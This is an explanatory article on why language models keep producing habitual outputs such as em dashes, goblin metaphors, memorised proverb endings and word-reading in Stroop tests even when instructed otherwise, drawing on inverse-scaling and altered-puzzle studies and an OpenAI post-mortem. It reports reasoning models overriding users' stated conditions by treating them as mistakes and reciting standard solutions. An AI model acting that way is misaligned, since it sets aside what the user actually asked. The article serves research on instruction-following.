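# Suppressing learned habitual outputs in language models

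## What a habitual output is and what it takes to suppress one

A habitual output is a word, format or answer that training has made a large language model's default in a given context. For example, a model given the first half of a proverb supplies the second half, and a chat assistant often answers a request for advice with a bulleted list. The model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece and adds one of them to the text. Suppressing a habitual output means making it less likely to appear, whether or not the model's internal representation of it also weakens.

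People usually want these defaults, since a model without them would be useless. They become a problem when an instruction forbids one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) begins with a user who asks for the capital of France and tells the model not to use the word "Paris". The model could reply "the city on the Seine" or say that the question has no answer without the word, but models often reply "Paris". A general weakness at following instructions doesn't explain this well, because the same models can carry out long instructions with many steps.

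### How training produces a habit

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program that runs the model then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding).

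Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the aim is to give a body of text the highest possible probability. A model does this best when its predictions match the frequencies in the text. If "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" nineteen times in twenty, the ideal prediction gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95. Strong defaults like this one are therefore an intended result of pretraining rather than a malfunction.

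Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example conversations and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, human raters or an automatic grader score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score often applies to the whole reply, so if high-scoring replies also tended to contain headings or a certain turn of phrase, those features can become more probable too, even though nobody meant to reward them. Post-training also teaches the model to follow instructions, so the same stage produces both the formatting habits and much of the model's ability to override them.

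Later experiments involve the model's internals, so this paragraph describes the main parts. Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads read the vectors at the current and earlier positions and write selected information into the current one. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, detecting patterns in the vector and adding to it in response. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into logits. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

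Since the components only ever add to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logit of any token as a sum:

logit of "Paris" = contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all feed-forward layers + contribution of the input token's own vector

The sum is exact only if the rescaling step just before the unembedding is held fixed. Some contributions are negative, and an attention head that lowers the score of a token it attends to is called a suppressor head. The model computes the next token from the vector at the last position of the input, but the words "do not use" are further back. Only attention moves information between positions, so the prohibition can affect "Paris" only if some attention head carries information about it forward.

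### Habit strength and the arithmetic of suppression

Habit strength, or P0, is the probability that the model gives the habitual output when nothing forbids it. Rana, who calls it "semantic pressure", computes it for single words. In the prompt, Rana instructs the model to answer with exactly one English word and then asks the question. The word may be in lower case, upper case or capitalised, with or without a leading space, and each variant is a different sequence of tokens, so Rana adds up their probabilities. Each probability is first multiplied by the chance that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". The same sum with the prohibition in the prompt gives P1, and P0 − P1 is the amount of suppression. Such a sum is hardly practical for a bulleted list or a dash, so one has to estimate P0 by generating many replies without the instruction and counting how many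 contain the habitual output.

Rana tried but failed to collect equal numbers of prompts across the whole range of P0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Of 2,500 prompts, 1,004 had a P0 below 0.2, 903 had a P0 of at least 0.8, and fewer than 600 fell in between. At least for one-word answers, this model usually has either a strong habit or almost none.

Violations, meaning responses that contain the forbidden output, became more common as P0 rose, and softmax gives a reason to expect this. If an instruction lowers the habitual token's logit by *d* and leaves all the other logits alone, it divides the token's odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by *e* to the power *d*, where *p* is the token's probability. Lowering the logit by 3 divides the odds by about 20, and lowering it by 6 divides them by about 400. At P0 = 0.95 the odds are 19 to 1, so lowering the logit by 3 makes them roughly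 even, and "Paris" still has a probability of 0.49. At P0 = 0.5, the same instruction leaves a probability of about 0.05.

| P0 | Odds | Probability after losing 3 logits | Probability after losing 6 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.045 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | 0.0055 | 0.0003 |

A real instruction is more complicated than this because it may also raise the logits of alternatives, so the change in the gap between their logits and that of "Paris" is what matters. The table still shows why a model can respond to an instruction and yet break it. Under greedy decoding, a probability of 0.49 can mean that the model outputs "Paris" every time, because "Paris" is still the most probable token if the other 0.51 is spread over many words.

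The table also shows a weakness of P0 − P1 as a measure. A push of three logits lowers a probability of 0.99 by 0.16, one of 0.95 by 0.46 and one of 0.10 by only 0.09. It is therefore fair to compare suppression only among prompts with similar P0, as Rana does.

A model has only one opportunity to slip in a one-word answer, but when told to avoid em dashes it can slip at every break between clauses. The chance of at least one slip therefore grows with the length of the text. If the model has a 1% chance of slipping at each of 100 independent opportunities, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reducing that to 5% would require a slip rate of about 0.05% per opportunity.

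The 63% chance of at least one slip assumes that slips are independent, which is a simplification. A first slip may well lead to more, because the model's own dash is now in its context, but that would not affect the chance of having at least one. The chance would be lower if slips were spread unevenly across texts, with many dashes in a few replies and none in most.

Even a weak habit can therefore persist despite an instruction to suppress it. Suppose a dash has a baseline probability (P0) of only 0.1 at each of 100 places in a text, and an instruction lowers its log-odds by three. The probability at each place falls to 0.0055, but about 42% of texts will still contain at least one dash.

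### Four explanations behind two kinds of reply

When the forbidden word "Paris" appears in a reply, the text alone does not show why. The model may not have understood the instruction, in the sense that nothing in its activations marked the word as forbidden. It may have registered the prohibition but suppressed the word too weakly. Or post-training may have led it to prioritize something else over the instruction, such as answering a factual question correctly, in which case we would ordinarily say it declined. A reply without the word is also ambiguous, because "Paris" may still have been strongly represented inside the model or may never have been represented at all.

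Under greedy decoding, Rana's model produced the forbidden word on 624 of the 2,500 prompts. In 40% of those failures, the instruction had lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the word. In another third, the probability fell by less than that or did not change, and in the remaining 27% it rose.

Rana reads the partial drops as a sign that the model understands the instruction but fails to follow it. This is probably right, but the evidence does not fully establish it. The experiment compared a prompt that prohibited the word with one that did not mention it. A general tendency not to repeat words from the prompt would also produce a drop, even if the model did not understand "do not". A third prompt that mentioned "Paris" without forbidding it would have helped to separate the two explanations.

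Declining is harder to detect. A one-word answer leaves the model no room to state a reason, and the probabilities could hardly change, just as they would if the model had missed the instruction. Telling the two apart would require varying who gives the instruction, or what justification comes with it, and checking whether compliance changes while P0 stays the same.

Rana has direct evidence that a model can comply while still representing the forbidden word. The method, a logit lens, applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the model had to answer at that layer. In runs where the model obeyed, the forbidden word's probability rose until about layer 25 (the 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27) and then fell, so the suppression came late. On the prompts with the strongest habits, the word's final probability averaged 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the instruction.

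### Precedents in psychology

Researchers adapted some of their tests of language models from experiments on people. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) had 100 students name the ink colours of words that spelled other colours, a task that researchers have since given to language models. Naming 100 colours took an average of 110.3 seconds, compared with 63.3 seconds for plain coloured squares, but conflicting ink barely slowed students who read the words aloud. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked 34 students not to think of a white bear. The students reported the thought more than once a minute, and those who had begun by suppressing it later thought of it more often than those who had not. In *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) pooled 31 studies and found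 that this aftereffect was small (0.19 standard deviations) and no longer significant after a correction for small-study bias. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, considers publication bias likely. While people are trying to suppress a thought, they usually succeed unless a second task occupies them. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to models by comparing the probability of a word after "do not mention X" with its probability after a neutral prompt. The prohibition is still in the prompt during measurement, so "rebound" in a model, a rise in probability caused by the instruction to avoid something, corresponds to the human effect during suppression and not to the doubtful aftereffect.

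### Where one can intervene

The easiest way to suppress a habitual output is through the prompt, but the user cannot control how much an instruction changes the word's logit. Naming the word sometimes raised its probability, so Rana proposes, but did not test, wordings that leave it out, such as "Do not mention any cities" or a request to avoid the word that rhymes with "ferris".

During decoding, the program that picks tokens can subtract any amount from a token's logit or ban the token outright. A ban works however strong the habit is, but it applies to strings, so someone has to list every spelling. It also blocks acceptable uses of the word, and the model may continue with a misspelling or a close substitute. A filter on the finished text, which Rana recommends for safety-critical uses, doesn't interfere with the writing. But if the model produces the habitual output at 1% of opportunities,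 the filter would reject 63% of texts with a hundred opportunities.

Someone with access to the model's internals can change its activations while it runs by altering the residual stream or switching off particular attention heads. Rana suggests targeting the last layers, because that is where suppression succeeds or fails.

Further training changes the model's weights, and therefore P0 itself. A prompt, a ban or an altered activation has to overcome the habit in every reply, whereas a model with a lower P0 needs a weaker intervention, or none. However, the change applies wherever the model is used, including for users who want em dashes.

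## Two habits observed in deployed models: em dashes and goblins

In November 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would now obey users who told it not to use em dashes, but kept them as the default. ChatGPT had previously ignored such instructions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. According to heise's *Sam Altman*, many readers had come to treat the dash as a sign of machine-written text, which could embarrass people who had put their own names to such text.

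### Em dashes and the custom instruction

The announcement concerned custom instructions, a field in ChatGPT's settings for requests that apply to every conversation. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a post on the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo conceded that users might have told ChatGPT not to use em dashes and still got them. She promised that custom instructions would now "stick across multiple turns". On 14 November, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT finally follows custom instructions not to use em dashes. A request typed into the chat itself may still fail, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*.

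Neither Simo nor Altman explained what OpenAI had changed or gave figures for how often the instruction failed before or after. OpenAI may have trained the model to give custom instructions more weight in general, or to follow this one rule in particular. Particle News' *ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 lets users disable em dashes via custom instructions*, an aggregator's summary of press coverage, mentions users who still saw occasional dashes but gives no count. Some slips would be likely even after a large improvement, because a long reply has many places where a dash could appear.

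In *The Last Fingerprint*, the independent researcher Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for thousand-word essays on ten everyday topics and counted the em dashes. Freeburg used the interface for developers, so ChatGPT's settings played no part. In a second experiment, four of the models wrote essays under three conditions. The first had no style instruction, the second banned markdown (the symbols that chat programs turn into headings, bullets and bold type), and the third added "Do not use em dashes" to the markdown ban. The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

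| Condition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| Markdown banned | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from before GPT-5, still produced about four dashes per essay when the prompt forbade them. That is slightly more than the human average Freeburg found in eight published essays, which was 3.23 per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12. The ban was also less effective in longer texts. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words, GPT-4.1's rate without instructions was 14.03, about a fifth higher than in the shorter essays, but its rate under the ban was 6.97, about four-fifths higher. The instruction may have had less effect further into the text, or each dash already in the text may have made the next one more likely.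 The longer test covered only three topics.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a strong habit and suppressed it completely. GPT-5.4 also dropped to zero, but this is weak evidence that it follows the instruction well, because it had almost no habit to suppress. At its default rate of 0.75 dashes per 1,000 words, ten essays would contain only seven or eight. OpenAI seems to have lowered that default by March 2026, at least for essays requested through the developer interface. Freeburg did not test GPT-5.1 or ChatGPT's custom instructions, so the counts neither confirm nor refute Altman's claim.

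The middle row also bears on Rana's untested proposal to leave the forbidden word out of the instruction. Banning markdown without mentioning dashes nearly eliminated em dashes for Opus 4.6, but it lowered GPT-4.1's rate by only 29%. Adding an explicit ban on dashes more than halved the remaining rate, so there is no sign that naming the dash backfired.

The origin of the habit is harder to establish. Freeburg hypothesises that models learn from markdown-heavy web text to mark boundaries with dashes, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens this tendency. The evidence for the first part is thin. A small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced four dashes in 8,186 words before post-training, which is far below the human average. Another proposal, which Freeburg considers compatible, is that the models learned the habit from digitised nineteenth-century books.

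The evidence for the role of post-training is better. Freeburg cites a post in which Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had adjusted the frequency of dashes in response to users' preferences. Dash rates also differ widely between companies. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 averaged 10.62 dashes per 1,000 words without a style instruction, while Meta's two post-trained models produced none. But the companies' pretraining data also differs, and outsiders cannot inspect most of it. To trace a habit to its cause, researchers really need the training records. OpenAI had them for a different habit and published part of what it found.

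### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) is a post-mortem of a habit in its models. From GPT-5.1 onwards, they increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. A model told one user that "ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and it did not find the increases especially alarming at the time. The percentages are based on ChatGPT's traffic before and after the launch,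 not on two models given the same prompts. The same release promoted a range of personality presets, so part of the rise could have come from users who switched to a more playful one.

The source became clearer with GPT-5.4, when the words grew more common again. They clustered among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" preset, whose system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation) told the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with the preset as without it, though a third of all mentions still came from responses without it.

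A prompt that asks for playful language only partly explains why a model would mention goblins in particular, so OpenAI examined the rewards used in reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the replies with those words higher. The figure does not measure the size of the bonus or the share of individual replies that earned one. If the words had no effect on the reward, replies containing them would presumably score higher in about half the datasets. OpenAI does not state how many datasets it audited, so an outsider cannot calculate how likely 76.2% would be by chance.

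OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, it tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented figures, mentions might triple from 3% to 9% of replies with the prompt and from 0.04% to 0.12% without it, where they would still be much rarer.

Some spread is unsurprising, because the same weights produce both kinds of reply. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a goblin habit into two small open models and found that how far it spread varied widely with the system prompt used in training. OpenAI's evidence for transfer from Nerdy is the parallel rise and the biased reward. This is a good circumstantial case, but OpenAI does not report training the same model again without the reward.

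The company also describes a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit from one model to the next. It runs through supervised fine-tuning, the training on example conversations, because developers often take the examples from a model's own earlier output. The loop has five steps:

1. The reward gives playful replies high scores.
2. Some of those replies happen to contain a goblin.
3. Reinforcement learning makes goblins more common in the replies that the model writes during training.
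4. Developers put some of those replies into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to imitate them and mentions goblins more readily.

Fine-tuning trains the model to copy whole replies, so goblins in the data have an effect even without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search confirmed that the words were in the data, but not how much of the habit they caused. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without those examples.

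### The remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This removed the prompt that most often triggered the habit but left the model's weights unchanged. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic then dropped. If former Nerdy users got goblins only as often as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two-thirds.

OpenAI also changed its training. It removed the reward that favoured goblins, which breaks the loop at the first step, and filtered out training data containing creature words, which breaks it at the fourth. Such a filter can discard good examples along with bad ones, as the frog example shows. But it also catches mentions of goblins that earlier models left in the data, which would remain if OpenAI only removed the reward.

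These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This is the clearest evidence in the post-mortem that the habit no longer depended on the prompt that first encouraged it, and that retiring the personality was not enough to stop it.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI therefore resorted to adding a ban to Codex's developer prompt, after employees noticed the goblins while testing the model in Codex. Simon Willison (2026) quoted the ban on his blog the day before the post-mortem. It covers goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the ban appeared twice in the prompt. Perhaps one mention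 did not work well enough, but the repetition could also be an editing mistake.

A ban like this takes effect at once and needs no further training, but it works only where the prompt contains it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin line, for users who enjoy the creatures. The command makes it possible to run the same tasks with and without the line and count the creatures in the output, but OpenAI reports no such count. It is therefore unclear how well the ban works, or whether listing creatures in every prompt sometimes makes the model more likely to mention one, as naming the forbidden word sometimes raised its probability in Rana's experiment.

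Users' reports cannot settle this either. Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), a repost of a press report, describes a developer who quoted GPT-5.5 calling a performance problem a "perf gremlin". An OpenAI engineer replied, "I thought we fixed this sorry." The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* reports that other users saw GPT-5.5 mention such creatures when they ran it through OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to AI agents. But OpenClaw may not have sent the model Codex's ban.

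OpenAI's remedies are hard to rank because of how it introduced them. It removed the reward and filtered the data for the same future models, so a later decline could be due to either. It retired the personality in ChatGPT while GPT-5.4 was in use, and it added the ban to a different product running a different model. Separating the effects would require changing one thing at a time, which is much easier in a small open model than in a commercial product.

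Nearly all the figures are also OpenAI's own, and press accounts such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* repeat them without an independent check. According to Techflie, Arena.ai, a website that evaluates models, made its own count and found that GPT-5.5 used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more often, especially outside its high-thinking mode. This supports OpenAI's report of a rise in GPT-5.5, but it is not evidence about the cause.

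Both counts date from the spring of 2026 and stop at GPT-5.5, so they cannot show whether the changes to training worked. Testing that requires a model that OpenAI began training after it had cleaned up the rewards and data. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, may be such a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safety topics such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment, so it is unlikely to include a count of goblin mentions. A fairly cheap test would be to run the same prompts through Astra and GPT-5.5, with no ban in either model's prompt.

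## Tests that set an instruction against something memorised in pretraining

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins in its traffic, but the counts depended partly on what users asked for. For a cleaner measurement, researchers choose a habit they can predict in advance. They write a prompt that has a very familiar continuation, such as the first half of a proverb, and add an instruction that makes this continuation wrong. Ideally they also include a matched control, a prompt of the same form in which the habit and the instruction lead to the same answer. If a model does well on the control and badly on the conflict version, it probably has no trouble with the format or vocabulary, and the conflict is the likely cause. The tests below use material from pretraining, whereas the Inverse IFEval benchmark applies a similar idea to conventions learned in post-training.

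The wrong answers matter as much as the score. A model that guesses between two options gets about half the questions right, so a score well below half means that something draws it towards the familiar answer. As with Rana's forbidden words, such a score does not show whether the model understood the instruction. When a test allows many answers, a mistake may have nothing to do with habit, for example if the model lost its place in a list or failed to make out an image.

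### A proverb with the wrong ending

Much of the early evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners among 99 submissions. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still build on the task designs.

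One winner, Memo Trap, has 936 items. A typical item tells the model to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and gives the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The two options are "heavy" and "fonder". The prompt contains the right answer, so the model only has to copy it, whereas Rana's prompts forbid a word.

A program computes the model's probability for each option as the next piece of text, then divides it by the sum of the two. The model itself writes nothing. If "fonder." has a probability of 0.60 and "heavy." 0.02, the results are 0.97 and 0.03, and the model gets the item wrong. With probabilities of 0.004 and 0.006, it would get the item right, although it would almost never write either ending. The score therefore measures how probable one ending is relative to the other, not how often the model would break the instruction in free writing.

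A model could also choose "fonder" legitimately, because the sentence could continue and still end in the required word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding a full stop to each option to rule out longer endings. Their printed example already has full stops, so perhaps only some items lack them.

Two other winners also set an instruction against something the model has learned from text.

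| Task | Items | What the model has to do | Habitual answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 936 | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | fonder | heavy |
| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | Repeat a sentence that contains the misspelling "prios" | priors | prios |
| Redefine | 1,244 | Treat π as 462 and give its first digit | 3 | 4 |

People find all three easy. Hired checkers agreed with the intended answer on every item in a sample of at least 50 per task.

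McKenzie and colleagues tested series of models from several companies, covering about five orders of magnitude in training compute. In most series, accuracy on Memo Trap fell steadily as the models grew. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM improved slightly at the largest sizes, but both series started above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 scored lower than every GPT-3 model. On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the misspelling, while larger ones corrected it more often. On Redefine, the largest model did worse than the smallest in every series and scored at or below chance in more than half of them.

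McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. This fits a finding they cite from Carlini and colleagues, that a model ten times larger memorises roughly 19% more of its training data.

But falling accuracy is weak evidence that larger models respond less to instructions. Suppose that without the instruction, a small model gives "fonder" odds of 5 to 1 over "heavy", and the instruction shifts the gap between their logits by 2 towards "heavy". The odds drop to about 0.7 to 1, and the model gets the item right. A large model that has memorised the proverb more strongly might start at 500 to 1. If the instruction shifts its logit gap by 5, the odds are still about 3.4 to 1, and the model gets the item wrong. The large model scores lower even though it responds far more strongly to the instruction. Distinguishing this case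 from a weaker response requires scoring the same items without the instruction to get the P0 of each.

Misreading is also hard to rule out. In one question from NeQA, another winning task, the model must choose what a beagle is *not* a type of, "dog" or "pigeon". Larger models favoured "dog", which looks like a habit, but McKenzie and colleagues think the models missed the negation.

Resisting Correction is less vulnerable to this problem, because each prompt contains example sentences with exact copies. But the examples in the printed item have no errors, so they fit "copy and correct" just as well as "copy". The downward trend was stronger in two post-trained model series, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Post-training may have taught these models that users like having their spelling corrected, in which case the habit does not come from pretraining alone. The comparison is not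 entirely fair to Anthropic's models, which were given plain text instead of the dialogue format they were meant to receive.

### Whether the largest models recover

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same eleven tasks on four sizes of PaLM, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. On six of the tasks, accuracy fell and then rose again as the models got larger. Wei and colleagues count Memo Trap and Resisting Correction among the six. Redefine was one of four tasks on which accuracy kept falling.

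Wei and colleagues propose that each task contains an easier "distractor task", which in Memo Trap would be completing the proverb from memory. On this account, the smallest models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models know the proverb and therefore get the item wrong, while the largest can also follow the instruction. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

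It doesn't fit Redefine well, because the smallest models in every series scored above chance there. They may have done so without following the redefinition. The prompt contains "462", which could make "4" a more likely answer from a model that has barely memorised the digits of π. If so, the later decline reflects stronger memorisation of π more than a weaker tendency to follow instructions.

The recovery was also incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues point out that large PaLM models still did worse than small ones on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction. Each curve has only four points, one per model size, from which to judge a change of direction.

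Including solved examples in the prompt helped somewhat. When Wei and colleagues added one, accuracy on Redefine no longer fell with size, and the largest model improved on all four tasks where accuracy had kept falling. An example doesn't remove the memorised value of π, so some of the earlier errors probably occurred because the task was unclear. But when McKenzie and colleagues tested various numbers of examples, accuracy still fell with size for Anthropic's models on Memo Trap and for DeepMind's Gopher on Redefine.

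Wei and colleagues then used an example with written-out reasoning, so that the model also reasoned before it answered. This helped models of at least 8 billion parameters on Memo Trap, though the largest did slightly worse than the second largest. On Redefine, only the largest model improved, by about six percentage points. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer.

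### Familiar skills under altered rules

A model can have a habitual way of doing a task, as well as memorised strings such as proverbs. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) compared tasks under their usual rules with the same tasks under altered ones. For example, the sum of 27 and 35 is 62 in base ten but 63 in base nine. The method of addition is the same, except that carrying happens at nine instead of ten.

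According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks with altered rules. The models did substantially worse than under the default rules, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. They usually still did better than chance, so they had some ability that went beyond the default rules.

Unlike the contest, the study by Wu and colleagues included a comprehension check, a simpler question that a model can answer only if it has understood the new rule. For base nine, the question might be which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the main tasks, so misunderstanding the rule is unlikely to explain most of the drop, at least for GPT-4.

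A model could also fail in base nine from lack of practice, since pretraining text contains far more sums in base ten. The wrong answers can help to separate this explanation from habit. A model that answers 62, the correct answer in base ten, has probably fallen back on the default rule, whereas one that answers 64 has applied the new rule incorrectly. An accuracy score counts both answers as wrong, so the gap in accuracy between default and altered rules is an upper limit on the effect of habit.

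### Altered versions of well-known puzzles

Famous puzzles suit this kind of test because a model has probably seen both the question and the answer many times. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant tries to win a car hidden behind one of three doors. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door gives the contestant a better chance of winning. If the doors are made of glass and the contestant can see the car behind the chosen door, switching would lose the car. A model that still recommends switching has probably recited the standard solution.

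Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, applied this method to elementary-school arithmetic and reasoning problems. Changing one phrase in a problem's conditions could cut the performance of leading models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%. Both models reason at length before they answer and can solve much harder problems, so a lack of general ability is an unlikely cause.

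The original problems serve as the control, but a model may do well on them because it remembers the answers. Suppose a model solves 95% of the famous problems, 70% of equally difficult new problems, and 35% of the altered ones. Of the 60-point drop between the famous and altered problems, 25 points reflect only the loss of a memorised answer. The other 35 reflect the memorised answer interfering with the altered problem. Separating the two effects requires a third set of equally difficult problems that don't resemble any well-known ones.

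Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call the same tendency "reasoning rigidity" in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, contains modified problems from AIME (an American mathematics competition) and MATH500 (a standard set of mathematics problems), along with redesigned puzzles. Reasoning models often overrode the user's clearly stated conditions and followed the familiar solution. Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three modes: interpretation overload, input distrust and partial instruction attention.

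Partial attention is a form of misreading in which the model processes only part of the prompt. In input distrust, the model detects the altered condition but treats it as a likely mistake by the user. This is sometimes reasonable, because people often misremember puzzles, and someone who asks about Monty Hall with an odd detail may well want the standard answer. Some errors on altered puzzles are therefore sensible guesses about what the user meant. If the user stated in the prompt that the change was deliberate, the standard answer would be much clearer evidence of a habit.

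The 60% figure also describes early reasoning models, as OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### The Stroop test on long lists

The Stroop task has a built-in matched control because the word "red" can appear in red ink or in blue. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave the task to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*. PNAS Nexus published the study in June 2026.

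*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test in which models received an image of a list of words and had to either read the words or name the colours they were shown in. The lists had between 1 and 40 items and were of five kinds: colour words that matched their colours, colour words that conflicted with them, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings such as "XXXX".

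GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicting lists fell sharply as the lists got longer. The figures in the middle column below come from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. The last column shows each figure multiplied by the length of the list.

| Words in the list | GPT-4o's accuracy | Colours named correctly per list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 |
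| 20 | 22% | 4.4 |
| 40 | 15% | 6.0 |

GPT-4o named about five colours correctly however long the list was. It may have started by naming colours and then switched to reading the words, with its own output making further reading more likely. The averages cannot confirm this because the correct answers might have been scattered through the list, but accuracy at each position would show whether they were. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from about 15 correct colours in a list of 20 words (76%) to about 10 in a list of 40 (24%).

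People maintain around 95% accuracy in much longer tests, according to TechRadar. The models read the words almost perfectly at every length and stayed accurate when word and colour matched, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*.

Good results on matching lists don't rule out poor vision, because a model that cannot see colours can still get them right by reading the words. The X strings are a more useful control because they contain no colour word to read. heise's *Stroop effect* reports that the models named the colours of these strings without error. Each string had as many Xs as a colour word has letters, so the items were also similar in length. A model that could not see the colours, or that lost its place after ten items, should have failed on the X strings too.

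Length alone seems to cause a few errors. Even on matching lists, heise mentions a drop in accuracy at 40 words. Reading and naming give the same answer on these lists, so the habit of reading cannot explain the mistakes.

The mixed lists are the best evidence that the errors come from habit. PNAS Nexus' news release, *AI fails classic attention test*, reports that accuracy on their conflicting items dropped to nearly zero. A model that simply read the words would score near zero, while one that guessed or confused neighbouring items would sometimes get the right colour by luck. Dolan gives 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude on long conflicting lists, but these figures probably belong to the mixed lists, since they match the release and disagree with TechRadar's figures.

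The release also includes a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a conflicting list of ten words with no instructions. It recognised the Stroop test and named seven of the ten colours correctly. Patel and colleagues conclude that recognising the task is not enough to perform it. This is plausible, but the evidence is a single conversation in which Claude had not been told to name the colours.

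In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements. All three models are now more than a year old.

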